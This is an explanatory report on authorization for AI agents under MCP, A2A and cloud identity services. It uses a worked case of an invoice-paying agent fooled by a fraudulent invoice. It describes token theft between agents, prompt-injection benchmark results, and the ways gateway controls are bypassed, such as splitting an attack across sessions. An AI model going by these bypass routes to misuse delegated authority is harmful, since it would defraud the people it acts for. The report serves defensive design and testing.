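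No rule ties the token to its presenter. The companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), acknowledges that requests made with a stolen token will look legitimate to the server. It tells clients and servers to store tokens securely and says that login servers should issue short-lived ones, much the same advice as the 2012 bearer standard gave. It doesn't mention proof of possession.

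The second rule also conflicts with DPoP, because DPoP tokens use their own label. Certificate-bound tokens use the "Bearer" label, so the firm could bind T to P's certificate and still follow MCP's rules, provided the payments server checked the certificate.

### Agents inside an MCP client

The MCP specification defines no role for an agent inside the OAuth client, so a server that follows it has no standard way to tell P from R if both use the invoice assistant's registration.

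One of the rules for clients can even remove a separation that was there before. Suppose a single MCP server offers tools for both reading invoices and making payments:

1. R opens an invoice. The assistant gets a token that permits reading.
2. P tries to pay. The server refuses and replies that payments need another scope.
3. The assistant asks for a new token that covers the old scope and the new one, and Alice approves.
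4. R opens the next invoice. If the assistant keeps one token for each server, R's request now carries permission to pay.

The specification tells clients to combine scopes in this way so that they keep permissions they still need. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the rule as helping agents on long jobs, and it does when there is only one agent. With three agents, the developer needs to keep a separate token for each.

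MCP offers a fairly easy way to register P separately. A client can use a web address as its identifier and publish its details there. This option predates the July revision, which deprecated an older method for clients to register themselves over the network. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from AGNTCY, a project that runs an identity service for agents, clients that use a web address authenticate with keys published there. The firm could publish one address for P and another for R, but the specification doesn't call for this, and the firm would still have to prevent R from accessing P's key.

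In another July change, "bound" has a different meaning. Clients must now store their login credentials by issuer and must not use them at a different login server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). This stops one login server from receiving credentials meant for another, but it doesn't affect which agent inside the client uses them. Tabata counts six authorization changes in the revision and finds no fundamentally new concept in any of them.

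### The ban on forwarding tokens

Suppose P calls a tool server, which then has to call an outside bank. MCP forbids the tool server from passing on the token it received from P. The tool server must act as a client of the bank and use a separate token issued by the bank's authorization server.

The bank can't tell whether someone has broken this rule, but its audience check enforces part of it, because a token addressed to the tool server should fail that check. If P's token was addressed to the bank, the tool server should have rejected it, and the bank has to rely on the tool server to have done so.

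The specification doesn't explain how the tool server should obtain a token that still carries Alice's authority. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) points to an open request on the project's site for explicit support for token exchange, and says that companies are improvising in the meantime. The easiest workaround is for the tool server to use its own standing account, but then the bank can identify only the tool server, not Alice or P.

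Some developers think the ban goes too far. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) argues that MCP servers should be allowed to check a token's issuer, audience and expiry and then forward it, as ordinary gateways do. This is reasonable when one company runs both the tool server and the service behind it, where a second layer of OAuth is a burden. The argument is weaker if a model has just chosen the tool server from a description. The checks confirm that P's token is valid at the bank, so an unfamiliar server that receives it could use it there.

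MCP also requires a proxy to get the user's consent for each client before forwarding it, if the proxy uses one fixed client identity with an outside service and lets clients register themselves. The separate consent page that gateways need is therefore mandatory in that case, though for each client rather than each agent.

### What MCP plans to add

In March 2026, *2026 MCP roadmap* listed DPoP among proposals that maintainers would review as time allowed but weren't leading. By August it had become a priority. *MCP roadmap*, the announcement of the new plan, says that authorization in MCP is built around a person approving access in a browser, but that callers are increasingly agents that act without their user present or pass narrower authority to subagents.

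Model Context Protocol's roadmap page, updated on 16 November, still lists DPoP as a specification to finalise, and the working group on agent identity was still forming. The next release has moved from an earlier target of December to 30 March 2027. Proposals have to be final about two and a half months before the release, so DPoP could miss it if the group isn't finished by mid-January. According to the page, these plans aren't firm commitments.

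The same group is to work on token exchange and workload identity federation. In workload identity federation, as *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) describes it, the platform that runs an agent issues it a short-lived signed token that identifies the agent. This would distinguish P from R only if the platform ran them as separate workloads, for the same reason as with SPIFFE.

One available extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets a firm's login server confirm a user's identity to another company's MCP server, so Alice doesn't have to log in again. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026) includes it in a test of whether different companies' products work together. The extension gives the firm central control over which applications its staff connect. But it concerns the user and the client, so it still doesn't distinguish P from R.

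### What an A2A agent card proves

An agent card lists an agent's skills, the address where it accepts tasks and the kinds of credential it takes. Version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, released in March 2026, sets out how to sign a card, though signing is optional. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that the same card always produces the same bytes, and signs those bytes. Anyone who fetches the card can put it into the same form and check the signature.

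Suppose R copies P's card, replaces P's address with its own and gives the card to O. The signature no longer matches, so O can reject the card. R could instead sign the altered card with its own key. A signature can include the address of the key needed to check it, so if O fetches the key at that address, R's card will pass. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) therefore tells developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they trust the organisation behind the key, a decision that A2A leaves to them.

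A card signed by a trusted organisation doesn't identify the sender of a task, because the card describes the agent that receives tasks. When O sends a task to P, P identifies the caller by the credential in the web request, and the A2A message itself contains no identity, as A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* explains. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* also treats who published a card and who is calling as separate questions. If O's credential is a bearer token and R has a copy, R can send P tasks as O, even if every agent's card is signed.

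A2A requires encrypted connections in production and requires servers to check authorization on every operation, so R can't read P's task just because it has learned the task's number. But the deployer chooses the kind of credential, decides how agents obtain it and writes the rules for what each caller may do.

### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

Version 1.0 also lets an agent stop and ask for authority it lacks. If P finds a bill for 800 euros, which is over its limit, it marks its task as waiting for authorization. O can then mark its own task the same way, and the request travels up until it reaches Alice.

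Alice says yes, but the specification doesn't define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can take it back. The working draft of the next version adds two prohibitions, which AGNTCY quotes. An agent must not treat the waiting state as permission for anything, and nobody may assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task. Any further rules have to come from the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension.

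An approval may come as an extra credential. In 2025, A2A had clients send such credentials in the body of the message, according to Red Hat's *How to enhance Agent2Agent security* (2025). Ghumare's guide to version 1.0 says they should arrive over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain can read the messages it passes along. In Alice's case, those agents would include R if O had asked R about the bill.

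AGNTCY outlines the credential that A2A is missing. It would name Alice, P and O, contain the thumbprint of P's key, and list the task's number and the exact action Alice approved. Nobody issues it yet, and AGNTCY says its own service doesn't. A server could check all of those fields, but it couldn't check a payment against the goal Alice gave O, because the goal is written in prose.

A2A requests also don't name the skill they are calling, which makes checking harder. P has to work out the skill from the text, so a gateway in front of P can't apply a rule such as "R may ask for payment history but not for payments". AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation they want. The declaration could only narrow what a caller may do, since otherwise R could gain permission to make a payment by declaring one.

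### What the cloud platforms add

The large cloud companies fill some of these gaps for agents that run on their own platforms. The three descriptions below come from the vendors' documentation, not independent tests, so they show what the products are meant to do.

Google Cloud has the strongest default. According to Google's documentation, its agent identity feature, introduced in late 2025, gives each agent deployed on Agent Engine a SPIFFE name and a certificate that Google manages. Google binds access tokens for its services to that certificate unless the developer turns this off. If P leaked such a token into a report, R couldn't use it from outside P's deployment. The identity belongs to the deployment, though, so O, R and P would share one if the firm deployed the invoice assistant as a single agent.

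Microsoft Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, gives an agent its own entry in a company's directory, but the entry has no password or key of its own. Companies create agents from a shared template, called a blueprint, and programs use the blueprint's credentials to request tokens for any agent made from it. If the firm made P and R from one blueprint, a program with the blueprint's credentials could request a token as either, even if the two agents had different names and permissions. The tokens in the documented examples are bearer tokens.

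The separation can also be lost when one agent calls another. Microsoft's *Agent to agent authentication*, which covers A2A connections in its Foundry service, describes a shared mode in which every user of an agent reaches the other agent under the same identity. Microsoft recommends this mode when all users should have the same access. If Alice and Bob both used O in this mode, P couldn't tell whose bills it was paying.

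Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity. An agent gets a token that represents both itself and its user, and uses it to fetch credentials for outside services from a vault. The vault stores these credentials separately for each pair of agent and user, so R can't request the ones Alice granted to P. But P still receives the outside service's own token, and if that is a bearer token, anyone who copies it from P's logs can use it. Separate identities also don't help much if their permissions are too broad, as they were in the AgentCore starter toolkit, which let agents read one another's memories.

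### Which IETF documents count?

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and vendors sometimes cite one as though it were a standard. A draft's name usually shows whether a working group has adopted it. Adopted drafts have names that begin with "draft-ietf", while individual drafts have an author's or group's own label in place of "ietf". Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, and the text can still change.

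| Document | Standing in 2026 | What it does for agents |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP, certificate-bound tokens, token exchange | Published standards | Tie a token to a key; swap one token for another |
| OAuth 2.1 | Adopted draft | Gives MCP its basic rules |
| Identity chaining | Adopted draft, out for final comments in spring | Carries a user's identity to another organisation |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | Adopted draft, version 4 in May | Underlies MCP's enterprise extension |
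| Client ID Metadata Documents | Adopted draft | Lets a client use a web address as its identifier |
| Transaction tokens | Adopted draft | Carry the caller's details between a company's internal services |
| Agentic JWT, the actor profile, actor receipts and hop proofs | Individual drafts | Name agents and record hand-offs |

The specifications that bind a token to a key are finished. The adopted drafts mostly concern users and clients, and those that would identify a specific agent within a client are all still individual proposals.

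*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the proposal with the broadest backing, suggests that agents need few new protocols. It describes how to apply OAuth and the IETF's work on workload identity to agents. Its authors work at companies that include Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. It is still an individual draft, and the July version expires on 7 January 2027. It is intended as an informational document, so nobody would have to follow it even if the IETF published it.

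*EPOP* (2026), another individual draft from July, proposes a proof of possession for messages that lack the HTTP method and URL that DPoP relies on. It lists gRPC, one of the three ways to carry A2A messages, among the systems DPoP doesn't suit.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate existing standards. The paper sets no requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it.

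### How many servers check anything?

In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 119 of them by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who asked. The scan is often cited as finding about 2,000 MCP servers without authentication, but Knostic did not test the other servers by hand.

That is still a bad result. If the 119 were a random sample, it would be unlikely that more than about 3% of the 1,862 required a login. But such a scan tends to find servers that answer strangers, and many MCP servers sit inside company networks, so the result is weak evidence about MCP servers in general. Showing a stranger a list of tools is also a less serious failure than letting the stranger use them.

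In October 2025 Astrix, which sells security for agents, examined the code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. It reported that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens that don't expire on their own, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The survey counted published code, so a server that thousands of firms run has the same weight as one that nobody runs. Still, the results fit MCP's own roadmap, which in November 2026 described existing servers as relying on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

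Neither count covers bound tokens. A server that accepts a pasted key can't check which audience the key was meant for or who is presenting it, so for many of these servers the first improvement would be to adopt ordinary OAuth.

| Protocol or platform | Audience check | Presenter check | Identity for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 revision | Required if the server uses these authorization rules | Not required; DPoP is unfinished | No, only for the client |
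| A2A 1.0 | Depends on the credential that the deployer chooses | Depends on the same choice | The card identifies the agent that receives tasks, not the caller |
| Google Cloud agent identity | Bound tokens are for Google's own services | On by default there | Yes, for each deployment |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Each token names its server | Not by default | Yes, but agents from one blueprint share its credentials |
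| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | Depends on the outside service | Depends on the outside service | Yes, and the vault checks it before releasing a credential |

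## Does binding stop an agent from being tricked into misusing its own authority?

Alice's firm now runs P as a separate process with its own key, and the payments server accepts T only with a fresh proof signed with that key. A fraudster sends the firm an invoice that looks like one from Brandt Paper, a regular supplier. The invoice is for the usual 480 euros but gives the fraudster's bank account number. R reads the invoice and reports the name, amount and account number to P. P signs a proof with its key and sends the payment.

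| What the payments server checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Issuer's signature | The login server issued T |
| Audience | T is for the payments server |
| Expiry | T is still valid |
| Scope and amount | T permits payments of up to 500 euros |
| Proof of possession | P's key signed the proof and matches the thumbprint in T |
| Current actor | P is acting for Alice |

All six findings are correct, and the fraudster gets the money. The server has no check on P's reason for paying.

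R copied this invoice accurately, and P did the job O gave it. A filter for injected instructions would find nothing, because the only thing wrong with the invoice is an account number.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar case that is easier to prevent, in which an email led a finance agent to make a payment when the user had authorised only a summary of the invoices. A read-only token would have blocked that payment. In this case, Alice did authorise payments, so P needs a token that permits them.

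According to the same review, proof of possession shows control of a key, but not that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. The review also notes that a language model, unlike Hardy's compiler, may choose differently from one run to the next, so P might reject a false invoice today and pay a similar one tomorrow. Repeated attempts therefore improve an attacker's chances. If P paid one false invoice in 50 on average, and each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent 50 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one payment.

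### What binding still contributes

Binding forces R to go through P, so R can't skip checks the firm builds into P, such as looking up each supplier and refusing to pay the same invoice twice. With an unbound copy of T, R could send payments itself and avoid those checks.

P's limits also apply. A false bill for 5,000 euros would fail, so the fraudster would have to split it into at least ten smaller bills, which somebody is more likely to notice. However persuasive R's report is, P can't use T to read the payroll.

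After the payment, the log shows that P's key signed the request. A stolen token is therefore an unlikely explanation, so an investigator can start with what P had read. But R doesn't appear in the log. The delegation chain in T lists only P and O, because R gave P information but no authority.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where the content behind each action came from. Few firms seem close to this. The review cites the Strata survey's finding that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Tracing a payment to the invoice that prompted it is harder than tracing it to a sponsor.

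### Should authority travel with the request?

Some security researchers think checking identities contributes to the problem. Hardy objected that the compiler received the file's name through one mechanism and permission to write to it through another. So when the customer named the billing file, the compiler used its own authority to write to it.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) turned this into a general argument against access control lists, which record who may use a resource. When a program asks for a resource by name, the system checks whether the program is listed. The program therefore exercises authority without selecting it, which they call ambient authority. Someone without permission to use a file can give its name to a program that has permission, and the program can then use its own authority on that file.

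Like Hardy, they prefer capabilities, which are references that carry their own permission. The customer had no such reference to the billing file and so would have had nothing to hand over.

The false invoice fits that description of the problem quite well. R supplies an account number, and P supplies the authority to send money there. The payments server can already verify that P sent the request, so a stronger identity check would not stop the payment.

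T isn't entirely ambient, because P has to present it. But Miller and colleagues warn that selecting an authority helps only if the program keeps track of what each authority is for. They compare a careless program to a person who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door. A program that attaches any token matching the server's address is acting much like that person.

Miller and colleagues also object that lists need an up-to-date name for every party. Administrators avoid this work by using broad identities such as user accounts, so all the programs under one account share its permissions. The invoice assistant's single registration had this problem. Giving each agent its own key mostly fixes it, but O still has to get an identity for every short-lived subagent.

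*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that the confused deputy problem cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, though it found no agent framework that enforces one throughout. Miller and colleagues make the weaker claim that capabilities prevent one common form of the problem, in which somebody names a resource they aren't allowed to use. A program that holds several capabilities can still use the wrong one, and they accept that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

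### Trying capabilities on the false invoice

Suppose the firm required whoever names a payee to also supply the authority to pay it. R has permission only to read, so it could not supply that authority, and the rule would block every real invoice as well as the false one.

Hardy's customer wanted the compiler to do something for the customer. R, by contrast, is supplying facts for a job Alice requested, and Alice wants P to use her authority based on those facts. The authority for each bill therefore has to come from somewhere other than R.

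When somebody at the firm orders 480 euros' worth of paper, the purchasing system could issue a capability to pay Brandt Paper's registered account 480 euros, once. When R reports an invoice, P would look for the capability that matches it. No capability names the fraudster's account, so P can't pay it. This works because a person chose the payee before the invoice arrived.

It doesn't work if P or O creates the capability from R's report. The macaroon that P narrowed to a single bill has this weakness, because P would write the fraudster's account into the restriction, and the macaroon would then authorize payment to the wrong account.

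OAuth tokens can carry equally specific authority. The login server could take the payee and amount from the purchase order and put them in the token's `authorization_details` field. It could also bind the token to P's key, so the firm doesn't have to choose between the two approaches:

| Event | Bound token for any payee | Unbound token for one order | Bound token for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
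| R copies the token | R can't use it | R can pay that supplier once | R can't use it |
| R reports the fraudster's account | P pays the fraudster | The server refuses | The server refuses |
| Somebody disputes a payment | The log shows that P's key signed | The log can't prove which agent paid | The log shows that P's key signed |

The bound token for one order does best in every row, but the results in the middle column are also fairly good. If the firm could have only one of the two protections, limiting the token to one order would probably save it more money than binding the token to an agent.

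Another reason to bind tokens comes from the capability literature itself. Miller and colleagues say that capability systems can control where authority spreads because the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. A program can send a message without being able to send a capability in it. When a capability is just a string, this protection disappears unless engineers replace it. T is a string, and agents constantly send each other text. Binding restores part of the missing protection.

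Hardy might have objected to this combination. He thought capabilities should be the foundation of a system, and wrote that when systems added them to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages sometimes outweighed the combined advantages. The firm would have to maintain both a list of agents and a permission for each order, but this seems worth the trouble for payments because the firm may need to prove later which agent paid.

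### Acting by relay

Binding can't stop agent P from deliberately letting agent R use P's authority. P can sign R's requests and send them to the payments server without giving R the token T or the key.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, called a forwarder, as a useful tool. Instead of giving another program direct access to a resource, a program gives it access to a forwarder that passes on requests. The first program can later switch the forwarder off, which also cuts off anyone the second program shared its access with. The same construction implies that any agent that can receive a message and use a resource can act for the sender. A rule that only P may use T therefore means that only P's key may sign.

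Confining authority completely means removing the connections along which it could spread. Alice can't disconnect R from P, because P needs information about the invoices, but she could narrow the connection by having R fill in a form with an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. P could then get the bank account from the firm's own records. The form would have no field for the fraudster's account and no room for a paragraph of instructions.

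Relaying is still much safer than copying a token, because P can refuse a request, count how many it has passed on, and record who asked. If the firm stops P, the relay stops as well. An unbound copy of T has none of these safeguards.

The relay argument is a reason not to use binding to ban all delegation. Developers would work around the ban, perhaps by sharing P's key, which would make the log wrong. The firm gets better records if it makes proper hand-offs easy.

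### A token for one declared action

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, proposes a token that works for only one call. Agentic JWT ties a token to an agent's prompt and tools, while SPT-Txn ties it to what the agent is about to do. For a payment, P would declare something like this:

```
{
  "tool": "create_payment",
  "params": {
    "payee": "Brandt Paper",
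    "account": "account-4471",
    "amount": "480.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "target": "payments-server"
}
```

The process has four steps:

1. P sends the declaration to the issuer.
2. The issuer puts it into a standard form and calculates a hash.
3. The issuer signs a token that contains the hash and P's public key. The token should expire within seconds.
4. P sends the token with its payment and proves that it holds the private key. The payments server calculates the hash again from the actual call and refuses the payment if the two differ.

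```
digest = SHA-256("spt-txn-intent-v1" || 0x00 || standard form of the call)
```

If something changed the account number after step 3, the hashes would differ and the payment would fail. R couldn't use a copy of the token either, because the server also checks P's key.

Coetzee calls this a direct defence against goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. If an agent declares a payment to Brandt Paper and gets a token for it, the agent can't use that token to pay somebody else. But it can declare the new payment and ask for another token, which the issuer will grant if the firm's policy allows payments to any account.

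In the false invoice case, the fraudster misleads P before P declares anything, so the token would contain a hash of the payment to the fraudster, and the server would confirm that P made exactly that payment. The draft acknowledges that it doesn't judge whether a declared action is wise, and that it offers no defence against an agent that does something harmful it is authorised to do.

The declaration is still useful because it gives someone else a specific payment to check. The issuer could compare it with the purchase order, or Alice could approve it on her phone, as she does in SUDP. The protection comes from that check, and SPT-Txn prevents P from changing the payment details afterwards.

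Putting calls into a standard form is also risky, because if the issuer and the payments server do it slightly differently, an attacker might find two different payments that pass as the same one. Coetzee ranks this as the most likely serious failure and requires both sides to share one implementation, which is reasonable within one firm but harder if an outside bank runs the payments server.

SPT-Txn is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 20 January 2027. The July 2026 version corrects two substantive errors in the previous one, which treated the IETF's OAuth security advice as its work on transaction tokens. The token format makes the hash optional, but a server that enforces this check must reject any token without one.

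### Limits that depend on earlier actions

A server that checks each request separately can miss harm caused by a combination of requests. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to email outsiders, but it shouldn't read a confidential file and then email it to an outsider.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, an August preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a gateway that remembers what agents have done during a session. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which runs outside the language model. It allows a call only if all six of these conditions hold:

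1. The caller has a verified identity in the delegation chain.
2. The call is within the caller's scope and budgets, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and the current version of the rules.
4. A high-impact call has an approval for that exact call.
5. The gateway can record its decision.
6. The call fits the task that the user declared at the start.

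The gateway relies on binding for the first condition. If R could pose as P, the gateway would apply P's permissions to R's requests and count R's payments against P's budget.

For the second condition, the firm lists forbidden pairs of actions. Once an agent has done one action in a pair, the gateway refuses the other for the rest of the session. The firm can also forbid longer sequences in a particular order, such as reading an invoice, changing a supplier's bank details and then making a payment. This would catch a common variation on the false invoice, in which the fraudster first asks the firm to update Brandt Paper's account.

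When one agent delegates to another, the gateway calculates the new scope. If each scope consists of resources, actions, data classes and forbidden combinations, combining scopes 1 and 2 gives:

```
resources  = resources1 ∩ resources2
actions    = actions1 ∩ actions2
data       = data1 ∩ data2
forbidden  = forbidden1 ∪ forbidden2
```

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but all the prohibitions that appear in either. The gateway also keeps a running total of what the agents have used, so it could stop P after twelve payments, which T can't do.

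### What the proofs assume

Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can harm never grows as authority passes down the chain. This follows from the way scopes combine, provided each agent inherits the running total of the agent above it. The result covers a single line of delegation, so it doesn't by itself limit what several subagents of O spend in parallel.

The other result is that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. To prove this, suppose an outcome requires both actions in a forbidden pair. When the agent attempts the second, the first is already in the history, so the gateway blocks the attempt.

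This result assumes that the list contains at least one necessary pair for every outcome the firm wants to prevent. It also assumes that the gateway decides on one request at a time, since two agents acting at the same moment could otherwise each complete half of a pair before the gateway detected it. Zhou and Zhang's survey identifies the same two conditions. The result depends mostly on the first, and a proof that the gateway blocks everything on a complete list doesn't help a firm find out whether its list is complete.

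User declarations can also weaken the list. If the declared task explicitly permits both actions in a pair, the gateway can drop that pair for the session, although it never drops the longer sequences. Alice's task includes reading invoices and making payments, so the gateway would have to drop a rule against combining them.

### The tests

Muruaga reports results for 3,154 test instances, 949 of which measure whether agents can still do their normal work. The main security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office tasks, banking, travel and Slack messages while attackers try to interfere. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of waiting for an attack to fool the model. This tests the gateway on the assumption that the model has already failed, which is the right assumption for P.

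The results below also include InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, two collections of prepared attacks in which every attack succeeds if nothing blocks the call.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the type | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
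| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

The gateway is very good at stopping theft that requires two steps but much worse at stopping harm that requires only one, as the InjecAgent figure of 60.4% shows. The results also depend heavily on the list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate for data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

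The protection also reduces how much normal work agents complete. Across the 949 tests of normal work, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those calls. In the banking tests, which are closest to Alice's case, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. A firm might accept this for payments, but it would notice the unfinished jobs.

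The session history may not have been necessary for these results. Muruaga also tested Progent, an earlier system that checks individual tool calls against rules. With hand-written rules, Progent also stopped every attack in the comparison, and its agents completed slightly more of their tasks. Session history should matter more for long, multi-step attacks, but Muruaga designed the tests of such attacks without outside attackers, and all the benchmarks are synthetic.

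### What the gateway still allowed

Of the 609 AgentDojo attacks, 18 succeeded despite the gateway. Four succeeded because the list lacked a rule against reading something and then deleting it. In the other 14, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user. If a task involved adding a calendar event, for instance, the gateway couldn't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's.

The false invoice belongs with those 14. P has a verified identity, is within its scope and budget, and is doing the task Alice declared, which is to read and pay invoices. The gateway would therefore allow the payment unless the payment's impact score was high enough to require her approval. Muruaga doesn't claim that the gateway would catch this, and leaves the details of individual calls, such as an account number, to other protections. The firm could perhaps define each supplier's account as a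 separate resource so that the gateway could refuse an unknown account, but it would then need a reliable list of suppliers.

An attacker can also split the attack across sessions. The gateway keeps no history after a session ends, so a fraudster could get Brandt Paper's bank details changed in one session and send the invoice in the next. This was the only one of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed against the gateway that succeeded.

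### Checking where the payee came from

The protections that stop the false invoice all rely on another source for the account number. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that information can inform an agent's decision without authorizing anything. P can learn from an invoice that Brandt Paper wants 480 euros, but it should get Brandt Paper's account number from a trusted directory.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests how to enforce this outside the model. The program that runs the agents labels each piece of content with its source and tracks which sources influenced a proposed action. The enforcement point then applies stricter rules to values from untrusted sources. In Alice's case, it could accept the amount from R's report but refuse an account number that came from an email.

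The review also proposes that an agent should lose permission to make changes after it reads untrusted content, until somebody authorises it again. This would be too strict for P, because every invoice comes from an outsider. Alice would have to approve every payment, and she would probably stop reading the requests after the first thirty. A narrower rule would let P pay accounts already in the supplier records and ask her only about new or changed ones.

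When P does ask, the approval page should show the payee and amount, and also that the account number came from an emailed invoice and differs from the one the firm paid last month. If the page showed only "Brandt Paper, 480 euros", Alice would approve the payment without hesitation.
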